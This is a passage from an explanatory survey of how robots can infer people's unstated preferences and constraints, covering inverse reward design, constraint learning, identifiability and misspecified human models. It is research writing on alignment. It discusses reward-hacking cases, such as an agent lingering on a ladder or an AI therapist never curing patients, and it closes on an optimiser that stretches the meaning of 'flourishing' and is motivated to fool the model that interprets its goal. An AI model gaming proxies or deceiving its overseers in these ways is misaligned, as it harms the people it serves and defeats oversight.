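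| Case | What the written reward shows | What the state shows | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain absent from training | Nothing, whatever weight the designer wrote for it | Something, if people have had a reason to cross it | A reward written for a map that includes it |
| Vase off every route | Nothing, if training had no vase in the way | Nothing, since it survives either way | Her route once the vase is in her way |
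| Breathable air | Nothing, if the air was always good in training | Nothing, since people didn't produce it | What people do where air is scarce, as divers and miners do |
| Messy room, busy owner | Something, if the robot could have tidied up in training | Very little | What she does with a free evening |
| Room shared by several people | The wishes of whoever wrote it | A mixture of their wishes | Who did what |

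In any of these cases the robot can also ask, if it knows what to ask about.

The far-away vase test, which RLSP failed, is the simplest case to resolve. If Alice moves her desk and the vase ends up in her way, a few trips past it will provide good evidence of whether she is careful.

Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer that we want the oxygen we need in the atmosphere, because it is there in spite of what people do. People mostly make the air worse by burning things, so a robot that assumed the state of the air resulted from human effort might conclude that they don't mind. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems, which might be able to change things like the atmosphere.

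### Too busy to tidy

Suppose Alice can either work or tidy her room each evening, and tidying takes only one evening. Working is worth 5 to her. Tidying is worth 2 if she likes a tidy room and 0 if she doesn't care. With β = 1, she tidies on 4.7 percent of evenings if she likes a tidy room and on 0.7 percent if she doesn't care. If the room is still a mess after ten evenings, a robot that started at 50 percent lowers its probability that she likes a tidy room to 40 percent. This reasoning is correct, but if she does like a tidy room, it has made the robot's estimate slightly worse.

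A free evening, when nothing else is worth doing, is much more informative than a busy one. On a free evening she would tidy up 88 percent of the time if she likes a tidy room and 50 percent if she doesn't care, so leaving the room untidy once lowers the probability that she likes it tidy to 19 percent. A robot that doesn't know about her work would draw the same conclusion if she left the room untidy on a busy evening.

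### Several people in one room

When several people share a flat, what the robot can learn depends on whether they can undo one another's changes. A vase in the hall survives only if everybody avoids it, so an intact vase is evidence about all of them, while a broken one shows only that somebody was careless. With a thermostat, anyone can change the setting back, so it mostly shows what the last person to touch it wanted.

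People with different goals may still share limits, and Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, examined whether a machine can learn these from pooled data. Their data are comparisons, in which people choose the better of two courses of action. Each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. They prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one if

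K > 2 × number of steps × largest personal reward or penalty per step

With 20 steps and personal rewards of at most 1, the guarantee holds only for a shared dislike whose strength, K, is above 40. It doesn't cover milder shared dislikes, which include many of the things people tacitly care about at home.

The pooled model also learns personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that a group supplying a large enough share of the comparisons determines the model's entire ranking. With ten possible courses of action, a share above 90 percent is always enough. In one of their tests, the majority wanted a simulated runner to stand still and supplied ten times as much data as the others, who wanted a speed of 5. The learned reward ranked safe runs above unsafe ones, as intended, but also overvalued standing still. Lin and Brown therefore keep the behaviours that people preferred and train a policy to combine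 them for each new task, instead of adding the pooled reward to the new task's reward.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward is *partially identifiable* if evidence can narrow it down but no amount of evidence can single it out. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. This becomes a problem when the robot moves to a place where those reasons lead to different actions.

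Suppose Alice often carries a vase to the next room. She can cross a polished floor, where she slips and breaks the vase one time in ten, or take a detour that is worth −2 to her. She crosses the floor 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, this means that crossing is worth −1 to her on average, so

w for the floor + 0.1 × w for breaking a vase = −1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Here are three of them, with their consequences in a new house where the floor is so slippery that she would fall half the time:

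| Weight on floor | Weight on breaking a vase | Value of crossing, old house | Value of crossing, new house | How often she would cross in the new house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 | 5% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 73% |
| −2 | +10 | −1 | +3 | 99% |

In the old house, an Alice who cares about vases behaves exactly like one who dislikes polished floors, and like one who enjoys breaking vases but dislikes the floor even more. A robot that stays in the old house can use any of the three corresponding reward functions. In the new house, the first would lead the robot around the vases, while the other two would lead it straight across.

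Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards various kinds of evidence leave open, even with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person, two rewards lead to the same behaviour if one can be turned into the other by two kinds of change. One moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, as in the example. The other is *potential shaping*:

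new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The machine receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. The total reward for every course of action from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, so the machine's choice between them stays the same.

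A perfectly rational person reveals less about her preferences than one who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would always cross the floor in the old house, and the robot would learn only that crossing has a reward above −2. The real Alice takes the detour on 27 percent of trips, so the robot can also infer how close the two options are.

Skalse and colleagues find that this ambiguity is mostly harmless if the robot works in the environment where the evidence came from, because it only needs to know what to do there. They also prove that if an action has different probabilities of leading to each result in a new environment, then for any value one picks, some reward fits all the old evidence and gives the action that average value in the new environment. The theorem assumes that reward can depend on an action's result. If reward depends only on the state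 and the action, it can't be moved between results. A sensible prior would also make the Alice who enjoys breaking vases very improbable, although her behaviour doesn't rule her out. But *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers ran into this ambiguity in practice when they tried to use a learned reward in a new environment.

For some people, behaviour may not be enough to infer their preferences, even in the original environment. People who use *hyperbolic discounting* give so much extra weight to the immediate future that their plans change as it approaches. They might prefer $60 in 31 days to $50 in 30 days, but take the $50 when the 30th day comes. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that their behaviour generally doesn't contain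 enough information to identify the policy that is best by their own reward.

### What a second environment adds

If the robot can watch Alice in the new house as well, it gets another equation. Suppose she crosses the slippery floor only 5 percent of the time. Crossing is then worth about −5, so

w for the floor + 0.5 × w for breaking a vase = −5

Together the two equations have one solution, with a weight of 0 on the floor and −10 on breaking a vase.

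*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing behavior in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward, if the environments differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching people with the same reward in different environments identifies that reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Watching one person in a single environment that changes over time would also work. This is encouraging for household robots, because homes change as furniture moves and floors get wet.

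*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates harmless ambiguity, where different numbers represent the same preferences, from ambiguity that a better choice of environments could remove. If the observer can choose any environments, the number needed to remove the second kind grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. He and Dragan's robot, which proposes new environments to its designer, is a practical version of this idea.

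Adding environments doesn't help with every case in the first table. The two-environment result applies to environments with the same states and actions, so it doesn't cover terrain that appears in neither. The paper on multiple experts also proves that identification can fail when there are *exogenous variables*, which the person's actions don't affect. If Alice likes sunshine, adding a reward for sunny days doesn't change anything she does, as long as the weather doesn't affect her other choices. Clean air is similar wherever people can't affect how clean it is.

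Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, if each can resolve an ambiguity that the other can't. For example, a proxy reward may show how much Alice values reaching the door quickly, while the room shows that she looks after her vase. Neither source reveals a preference that both the designer and the residents took for granted.

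### Preferences that the robot can't represent

Even clear evidence can't lead a robot to the right explanation if that explanation isn't among its hypotheses, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

Suppose Alice takes a detour along the carpet by the far wall every afternoon because her baby is asleep in the next room. The robot has features for vases, carpets and doors but none for noise. Her detour leaves a trace, but the robot attributes it to a liking for carpets. It may then vacuum the carpet at nap time and count this as doing what she wants.

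A robot would miss fewer preferences if it had a feature for every individual state and action, since it could then at least represent "never go there". But such a rule doesn't carry over to another house, because the robot has learned which tile to avoid and not that the reason was a vase.

### Options that people pass up

Scobee and Sastry (2019) use such a list of states, actions and features in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the robot already has the reward function and only has to infer what is forbidden. If a person repeatedly passes up an option that would yield more reward, that option is probably forbidden.

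For example, suppose Alice wants to cross her garden in as few steps as possible, and each step has a reward of −1. She can take two steps across a flower bed, four steps past the gate or six steps round the shed. She goes past the gate. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| What is forbidden | Flower bed | Gate | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| The flower bed | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
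| Going round the shed | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |

Her actual route is about 7.5 times as probable if the flower bed is forbidden as it is if nothing is forbidden. If she goes past the gate three times, the probability of that prohibition, as opposed to none, rises from 50 percent to 99.8 percent. Prohibitions on things nobody would want to do leave almost no trace. A ban on going round the shed, for example, barely changes the probability of her route, because she would hardly ever have gone that way.

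Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person did. They tested it on simulated agents and on recordings of people walking. For the recordings, they first learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle that had appeared there. If Alice had stepped on the flower bed even once, to fetch a ball, the algorithm could no longer infer that it was off limits. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to environments where chance plays a part and people accept some risk. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on it and gave its name to a line of later methods.

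A "constraint" here can be either a rule or a physical limit. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular driver never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s², because the engine can't. A robot with a better engine should still obey the speed limit, but it shouldn't limit its acceleration to 4 m/s².

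### The crash and the point of no return

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show a less obvious way that these methods mix up what people want with what they can do. If a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s on a road too narrow to turn, and its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. A driver who wants to avoid the wall will never be going that fast within 50 metres of it. She would drive the same way whether her rule were "don't hit the wall" or "don't get into a position where you can't avoid hitting the wall".

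Control engineers call the states in which the crash has happened the *failure set*, and the larger set of states from which it is inevitable the *backward reachable tube*. The rules "never crash" and "never enter the tube" allow the same behaviour, because entering the tube makes a crash inevitable and every crash happens inside it. A constraint learner marks as forbidden the states that an unconstrained agent would visit but the expert never does. Qadri and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation and demonstrations that cover every safe state, the learner marks the whole tube.

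They tested this on a simulated car driving round a circular obstacle, with about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. A sluggish version of the car had less than half the control over speed and steering that an agile version had. For both versions, the learned constraint roughly matched the tube, which they computed separately. The sluggish car's tube was larger than the agile car's, which was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier research often used agile systems, which may be why people assumed that these methods recover the obstacle itself.

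The result matters when another machine uses the learned constraint. A car with brakes twice as strong can stop in 25 metres, but if it learned from the weaker car, it will avoid travelling at 20 metres per second between 25 and 50 metres from the wall, even though that would be safe. In some tasks it may find no permitted plan. Similarly, if Alice stays a metre from the vase when carrying a full tray, a household robot that can stop instantly might treat that metre as forbidden.

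Qadri and colleagues also expect a sluggish machine to be too cautious when it learns from a moderately agile one. That seems wrong if the agile machine can do everything the sluggish one can. Wherever the sluggish machine can stay safe, the agile one could do the same, so the sluggish machine's safe routes never enter the forbidden states. The sluggish machine is instead in danger of crashing. At 40 metres from the wall, the car with weak brakes is outside the 25-metre zone but can no longer stop in time. It has to plan ahead based on its own brakes instead of just checking whether its present state is allowed.

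As a remedy, they suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. With the two cars, this would reduce the zone from 50 metres to 25. The zone would narrow to the wall only if one of the demonstrators could stop almost instantly. They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how a machine moves, but they leave both ideas to future work.

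### Learning the limits without breaking them

A program can identify what a person passed up only if it can work out what else she could have done. Many methods do this by trial and error, which can involve breaking the rules they are meant to learn, or by using recordings of agents that may have broken them. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that needs only safe demonstrations. The program first learns from these how the environment responds to actions. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, varies the actions slightly and simulates the results. If a variation would have earned more reward, including an estimate of the reward that could follow, the program treats it as probably forbidden.

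An expert who always does the best permitted thing would have chosen the better variation if it had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that any such variation must break a constraint somewhere, provided that the expert is optimal and that the simulation and the estimates of later reward are exact. None of these conditions holds perfectly in practice, and an improvement that the expert overlooked would look like a prohibition.

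In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the new method learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method that also used possibly unsafe data reached 0.43. Robots that planned with the new method's regions still spent 4 to 9 percent of their time in truly forbidden regions, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the earlier method. On five more complex simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent. The method requires a known reward, and its simulated alternatives become less reliable the further they are from what the expert did. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) adds safety margins to allow for errors in its model of how things move.

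Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train a policy directly instead of recovering the constraints, since different sets of constraints can explain the same safe demonstrations. They discourage the policy from valuing unfamiliar actions more highly than the expert's actions in similar states. This avoids choosing between explanations but leaves no explicit rule that a person could check or another robot could use.

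A machine can also request demonstrations that would resolve its uncertainty. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) describe a program that estimates where the constraints lie and uses that estimate to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. In simulations and on real hardware, the program located the constraints more accurately than it did when the start and goal were chosen at random. In Alice's garden, the robot could ask her to start from a spot where the quickest route goes round the shed. If she still avoided that route, the robot would have evidence of a prohibition that her usual walks could hardly reveal.

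## What if the model of the person is wrong?

A robot can learn from what Alice did only if it has a model of how she chooses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a general model that covers both inverse reward design and learning from the initial state. A person picks from a set of options, each option stands for some behaviour, and she is exponentially more likely to pick an option if its behaviour earns more true reward:

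P(choice | w, options) = exp(β × expected reward of the chosen behaviour) / Σ exp(β × expected reward of each option's behaviour)

The person's options are mostly implicit, so the robot has to supply the list of options and the behaviour each one stands for.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy reward | Rewards the designer could have written | What the robot would do with that reward in the training environment |
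| The state of a room | States Alice could have left it in | The pasts that lead to that state |
| A demonstration | Routes she could have shown | The route itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is or carrying on |

RLSP differs slightly from the second row, because its options are whole pasts.

A single formula makes it easy to combine evidence. If each choice depends only on w, the robot can multiply the probability of the designer's proxy given w by the probability of the state of her living room given w. It can also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged it onto a better path, she probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

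The robot observes only the person's choice. It has to assume what the options were and how the person chose between them, and it can be wrong about both.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts, but she hasn't noticed it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

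A robot that uses IRD can make the same mistake. When the training environment in the lava example contained lava, the designer's choice of the dirt proxy raised the probability that she hates lava to 95 percent. But if she never noticed the lava on the map, she was choosing only between dirt and grass, and the probability should be 47 percent. In a lived-in room, a picture might hang crooked because Alice can't reach it. A robot that thinks she could have straightened it will infer that she likes it that way. These errors matter a great deal for tacit constraints, because much of the evidence for such constraints comes from what people could have done but didn't.

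Freedman and colleagues tested errors about a person's options on four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options.

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
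|---|---|---|
| Fewer than she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than she had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| More than she had | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different ones | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the mistake helped. The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to how well the robot did.

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. Its loss in one case equals its gain in the other, so its expected loss is zero. In their tests, the robot tended to be overconfident when the set was too small and underconfident when it was too large.

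The last row is much worse, with a loss of 24.7 in the most extreme case, because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose Alice has only two routes, one crossing four lava cells and the other five, and she takes the four-cell route. If her weight on lava is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and β = 1, her choice makes it 73 percent likely that she dislikes lava. But if the robot doesn't know about the five-cell route and thinks she could have taken routes with one lava cell or none, it will be 99 percent sure that she likes lava.

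Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of options, which makes the case in the last row less likely. That helps only a little here. If the robot adds the five-cell route to its set, it is still 95 percent sure that she likes lava, because the set still includes two better routes that were never available to her. In the room example, a larger set means assuming that Alice could have changed more than she could, and that assumption is what made the crooked picture look like a choice.

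A robot can misread a person's preferences if it assumes she considered even one option that she didn't. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided all the lava and stopped somewhere else. Her demonstration crossed some lava on the way to the goal, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions from it, losing 0.67 in reward. The error is easy to detect only when a person chooses an option the robot thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour.

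### Goals or faults?

A robot might know Alice's options exactly and be able to predict everything she does, but still be wrong about what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce that behaviour.

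Suppose Alice walks round the vase except when she is tired, when she knocks it over. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

| What she wants | How she plans | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase | Well, but clumsily when tired | Protect the vase |
| An intact vase when fresh, a broken one when tired | Perfectly | Break the vase when she is tired |
| A broken vase | As badly as possible, except when tired | Break the vase |
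| Nothing | She does the same things whatever she wants | Anything |

The third row follows from a general rule. If the reward changes from R to −R, and the planner changes to one that pursues the opposite of its reward, behavior stays the same. A rational person with reward R therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse one with −R. The formula at the start of this section has the same property, because exp(β × reward) stays the same if β and the reward both change sign. IRD and RLSP avoid the perverse reading by assuming that people tend to choose what is good for them.

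If the model of Alice is correct, watching her in a second house can resolve some of the remaining ambiguity about her preferences, but it can't show whether the model is correct, because a perverse planner would behave the same way in both houses.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the reward and the planner. Flipping the two signs takes very little extra code, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The second and fourth rows may be simpler still. A program for either needs little more than a description of what Alice does, whereas a program for the first row also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes, which can take a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected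 how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of those people's behavior has to specify the size of each effect.

It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation took a single character. Still, the sign flip alone shows that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right explanation.

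The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake, and it can't get these from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and nobody would think that Alice wants to break her vase but irrationally fails to. Ordinary cases are harder to judge. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Perhaps she underestimated the work, or perhaps she enjoys long nights of writing. A robot that believed the second explanation might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

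### Mistakes that repeat

The choice formula also implies that mistakes are random, so making a mistake once doesn't make it more likely next time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that IRD makes this assumption and leave systematic errors to future work. Ratner and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat a designer's rewards for different environments as independent choices.

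Suppose the designer in the lava example has candidate C's weights, and so minds grass no more than dirt, but wrongly believes that grass damages the robot's wheels. She picks the dirt proxy, which favours candidate A over C by 7.4 to 1. If she picks it on five similar maps, the robot multiplies the likelihoods and gets about 22,000 to 1, even though all five choices come from the same mistaken belief. If her mistakes always repeat like this, the other four maps add no information and the odds should still be 7.4 to 1. Asking designers for more rewards therefore corrects only the mistakes they wouldn't repeat.

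### Means that become ends

Designers often make the mistake of rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Winning at chess is easy to separate from progress towards it, and few other goals are so easy to write down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that a player who wants only to win cares about her queen as a means to winning, so a suitable reward function is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

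Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this mistake can turn out in a three-state example. A machine begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can go to the goal, which has a reward of M, and then return to the waiting state. It can also stay in the waiting state or the intermediate state indefinitely.

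Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal, so she gives it a proxy reward of 5 instead of −1. These are the average rewards per step:

| Plan | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

Because the machine can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps, even a reward of 100 averages about 1 per step. It earns much more proxy reward by never leaving the intermediate state, which is the worst possible plan under the true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for that state would have the same effect.

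Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. The *value* of a state is the expected reward from following a good plan from there on. The intermediate state has a high value, about 97 more than the waiting state, although its own reward is −1. If the proxy mixes true reward with value, then however small the share of value, the machine will stay in the intermediate state forever if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2 percent is enough.

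The example works only if the machine can't visit the most rewarding state often but can linger in an unrewarding state that leads there. Both conditions hold in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may start by asking a patient to put off washing her hands for a minute and then gradually extend the delay. A program that earned reward for each short delay would have no incentive to extend it, since the rewards would stop once the patient recovered.

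Learned rewards can mix means with ends because people's choices mix them. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the machine assumes that they consider only the reward within each clip. In practice, they also consider where the clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value of each state, apart from a constant.

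IRD offers some protection, because it ignores the written numbers. If the robot could not linger in the intermediate state during training, the reward of 5 would have produced good behaviour in training, and the robot would remain unsure what that state was worth. RLSP can also partly separate means from ends, because it assumes that Alice plans ahead, but only up to the moment the robot starts.

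Designers sometimes deliberately reward a means to a goal, because a limited learner may never find a distant goal otherwise. For example, a thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' simulated creature. IRD can interpret such a reward correctly if its agent model describes the limited learner, because the robot can then infer that the creature would have done worse without the penalty. If the agent model assumes a perfect planner, the robot may conclude that the designer cared about drinking itself. Potential shaping is a safer way to help a learner, because staying in a state earns nothing extra.

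### Modelling the faults

One response is to include people's errors and biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In one example, a person heads for a vegetarian café but comes to a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose the café is worth 8 to her and a doughnut 5, the café is one step beyond the shop, and she discounts each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of steps to it. Four steps before the shop, she prefers the café, because its discounted value is 1.33 and the doughnut's is 1. At the shop door, the values are 4 and 5, so she chooses the doughnut. Someone who foresaw this might take a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

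Their program weighs combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting by how well they explain a person's actions. They gave it records of three outings. The person went to a doughnut shop on two of them and took the long way round to a café on the third. The program put the probability that the person prefers the café at 59 percent, and 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the same outings agreed that the person prefers it. A model that assumed the person was consistent over time inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

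If the robot's model accounts for a person's irrationality, that irrationality can even make her preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards near it are, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot which one is larger.

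This reply assumes that the person's real fault is on the list. If it isn't, the robot will attribute her behaviour to another fault or to a preference. The evidence may also fit several faults equally well. If she takes the long way round, past a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a similar remedy for the confusion of means and ends. They assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect afterwards, and their method learns both from the same comparisons. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She will prefer clips in which it goes left. The method can attribute this preference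 to her expectations, so the inferred reward is still for reaching the treasure. The method allows her expectations to be wrong, but assumes that they come from a single consistent picture of how things will continue.

### Learning the faults from data

A machine could also learn from examples how people turn their wishes into behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated people who had various biases. In one version, a neural network first learned to imitate their planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In the other, the network had no known rewards but started out as a nearly optimal planner.

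With the same kind of network, a robot that assumed people were perfectly rational earned 67 percent of the available reward on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80 percent. Robots that learned how people planned earned 90 percent with known rewards and about 86 percent without them. When the researchers removed the near-optimal starting point from the version without known rewards, the robot earned almost nothing, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

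Shah, Gundotra and colleagues still considered their findings mixed. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning model led to 98 percent of the available reward, while the learned models led to about 87 percent. They concluded that the network's approximations reduced the reward more than learning the biases increased it.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, got better results by leaving out the planner. Their network predicts the reward for a state directly from that state and some behaviour. In a version adapted to the 2019 test, it came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person. It could also interpret gestures. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance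 to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

The network also coped with demonstrators that consistently aimed for the wrong place, because it could learn to reverse a consistent error. In principle, it could do the same for a person who always acted against her own preferences, since the examples with known rewards would reveal this.

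This approach assumes that the researchers know the true rewards for many tasks, and that people behave in new tasks as they did in those. Schwarzer and colleagues mostly used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the arm learned almost nothing about moving objects. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

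Requiring known rewards is nearly circular when the aim is to infer tacit constraints. In these experiments, a simulator supplied the rewards. In Alice's house, somebody would have to write down her complete true reward for many tasks, including how much she cares about the vase, and if people could do that, there would be little left to infer. A robot might still learn the general pattern of people's mistakes from simpler tasks and use it to interpret Alice, provided she makes the same kinds of mistakes at home.

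### Trusting each choice less

The simplest precaution is to keep β low, so that no single choice changes the odds much. In the example of the repeated mistake, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 reduces the odds after five maps from 22,000 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, which is right for five copies of one mistake. If the five choices had been independent, however, the robot would lose most of what it could have learned from them.

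A low β makes the robot less confident but doesn't change which preference it thinks is most likely. It still assumes that people choose the best option more often than any other. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that, even with unlimited data, the Boltzmann model reliably identifies the best behaviour only if that assumption is true. In the example where the robot was wrong about Alice's routes, a β of 0.2 lowers its confidence that she likes lava from 99 percent to 72 percent. That may be enough doubt to make it ask her, and a cautious planner would stay out of the lava, but a robot that planned for the average reward would still go in.

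## Do language models already know what people leave unsaid?

A designer may forget about lava, but many other people have written about it, often after it caused them problems. A language model trained on their text could supply a prior over the designer's preferences, which would determine the inference when neither the written reward nor the state of the environment provides any evidence.

Suppose a language model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the designer has candidate B's weights, which give lava −5, rather than candidate A's, which give it 0. Her choice of the dirt proxy on a map without lava is equally likely under either candidate, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

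With these odds, the robot can stay out of the lava without planning for the worst case. In the earlier choice between a shortcut across lava and a detour worth −4, the shortcut averages −3.5 at even odds between A and B, but −5.95 at 99 to 1 in favor of B. A robot that plans for the average takes the detour whenever B's probability is above 60 percent. Because people write about gold and lava very differently, the robot can also pick up an unexpected pot of gold, which a worst-case planner would avoid along with the lava.

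RLSP could use the same kind of prior. If its prior is centred on zero and Alice never went near the vase, the weight on broken vases stays at about zero and the robot walks through the vase. If the prior for broken vases is centred on −1, the weight stays at about −1 and the robot goes around it.

However, the language model has to give its odds before it sees the designer's proxy reward. If it sees that reward first, and the robot then applies the IRD formula to it, the robot counts the same evidence twice.

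### Borrowing people's assumptions about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes, so a machine needs further assumptions. Armstrong later proposed getting those assumptions from a language model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had questioned whether the proof mattered in practice, since nobody could seriously think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her, so the moves alone don't show whether a player was trying to win.

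Armstrong described both situations to GPT-3, an early language model. Its answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat the computer, and that in a private game against his daughter he more likely wanted to encourage her. He concluded that people's writing contains the assumptions they use to interpret one another, and that a model trained on that writing can apply them.

He saw two remaining problems. The model works on descriptions, so a word such as "flourishing" has to mean the same to the model as it does to people. The model also has to extend the word sensibly to situations nobody has written about. One reader replied that a capable model should have neither problem, because patterns in text reflect patterns in the world. The counter-argument was that a system optimising for "ensure human flourishing" can achieve the goal more easily if it can stretch the meaning of "flourishing".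 Leaving the interpretation to a separate model would prevent this, but the optimising system would then have an incentive to fool that model.

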